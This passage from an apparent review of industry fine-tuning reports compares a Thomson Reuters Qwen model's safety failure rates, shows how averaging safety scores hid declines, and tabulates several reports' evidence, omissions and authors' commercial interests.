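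The broadest safety testing comes from Thomson Reuters. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes further training of a 397-billion-weight Qwen model for legal, tax and news work. The final run cost under $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million, mostly for reusable research and infrastructure. When both models reasoned before answering, the failure rate on 11,167 safety cases was 4.1% for the original model and 6.7% for the tuned one.

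Averaging the report's three safety tests would have hidden the declines in two of them. The average rose from 71.4% to 83.6% because the political neutrality score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%.

All these reports come from people close to the products, and the table shows what else a reader would need to know before relying on them.

| Report | Safety evidence | Main omissions | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
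| Wang | Wrong approvals, judged by one scheduler | Live use, upkeep and harmful behaviour outside the task | The author is affiliated with Phoebe |
| Celikik and colleagues | None on harmful output | Cost of earlier processing steps and of requests passed to GPT-5.4 | The authors work at Preply |
| Nair and colleagues | 982 harmful requests | Costs, and a comparison without the safety examples | The authors tested their own production system |
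| Dey and Kumar | Error gaps by sex and race | Real customers, upkeep and harmful text | One author works at SumUp, a payments company |
| Intercom | Rates of invented answers | Detailed methods, costs in dollars and refusal tests | Intercom sells the agent |
| Chen, Parker and colleagues | 11,167 cases in seven categories | Attacks that adapt to the model, and human checks of the automatic judge | Thomson Reuters argues that institutions should own their models |
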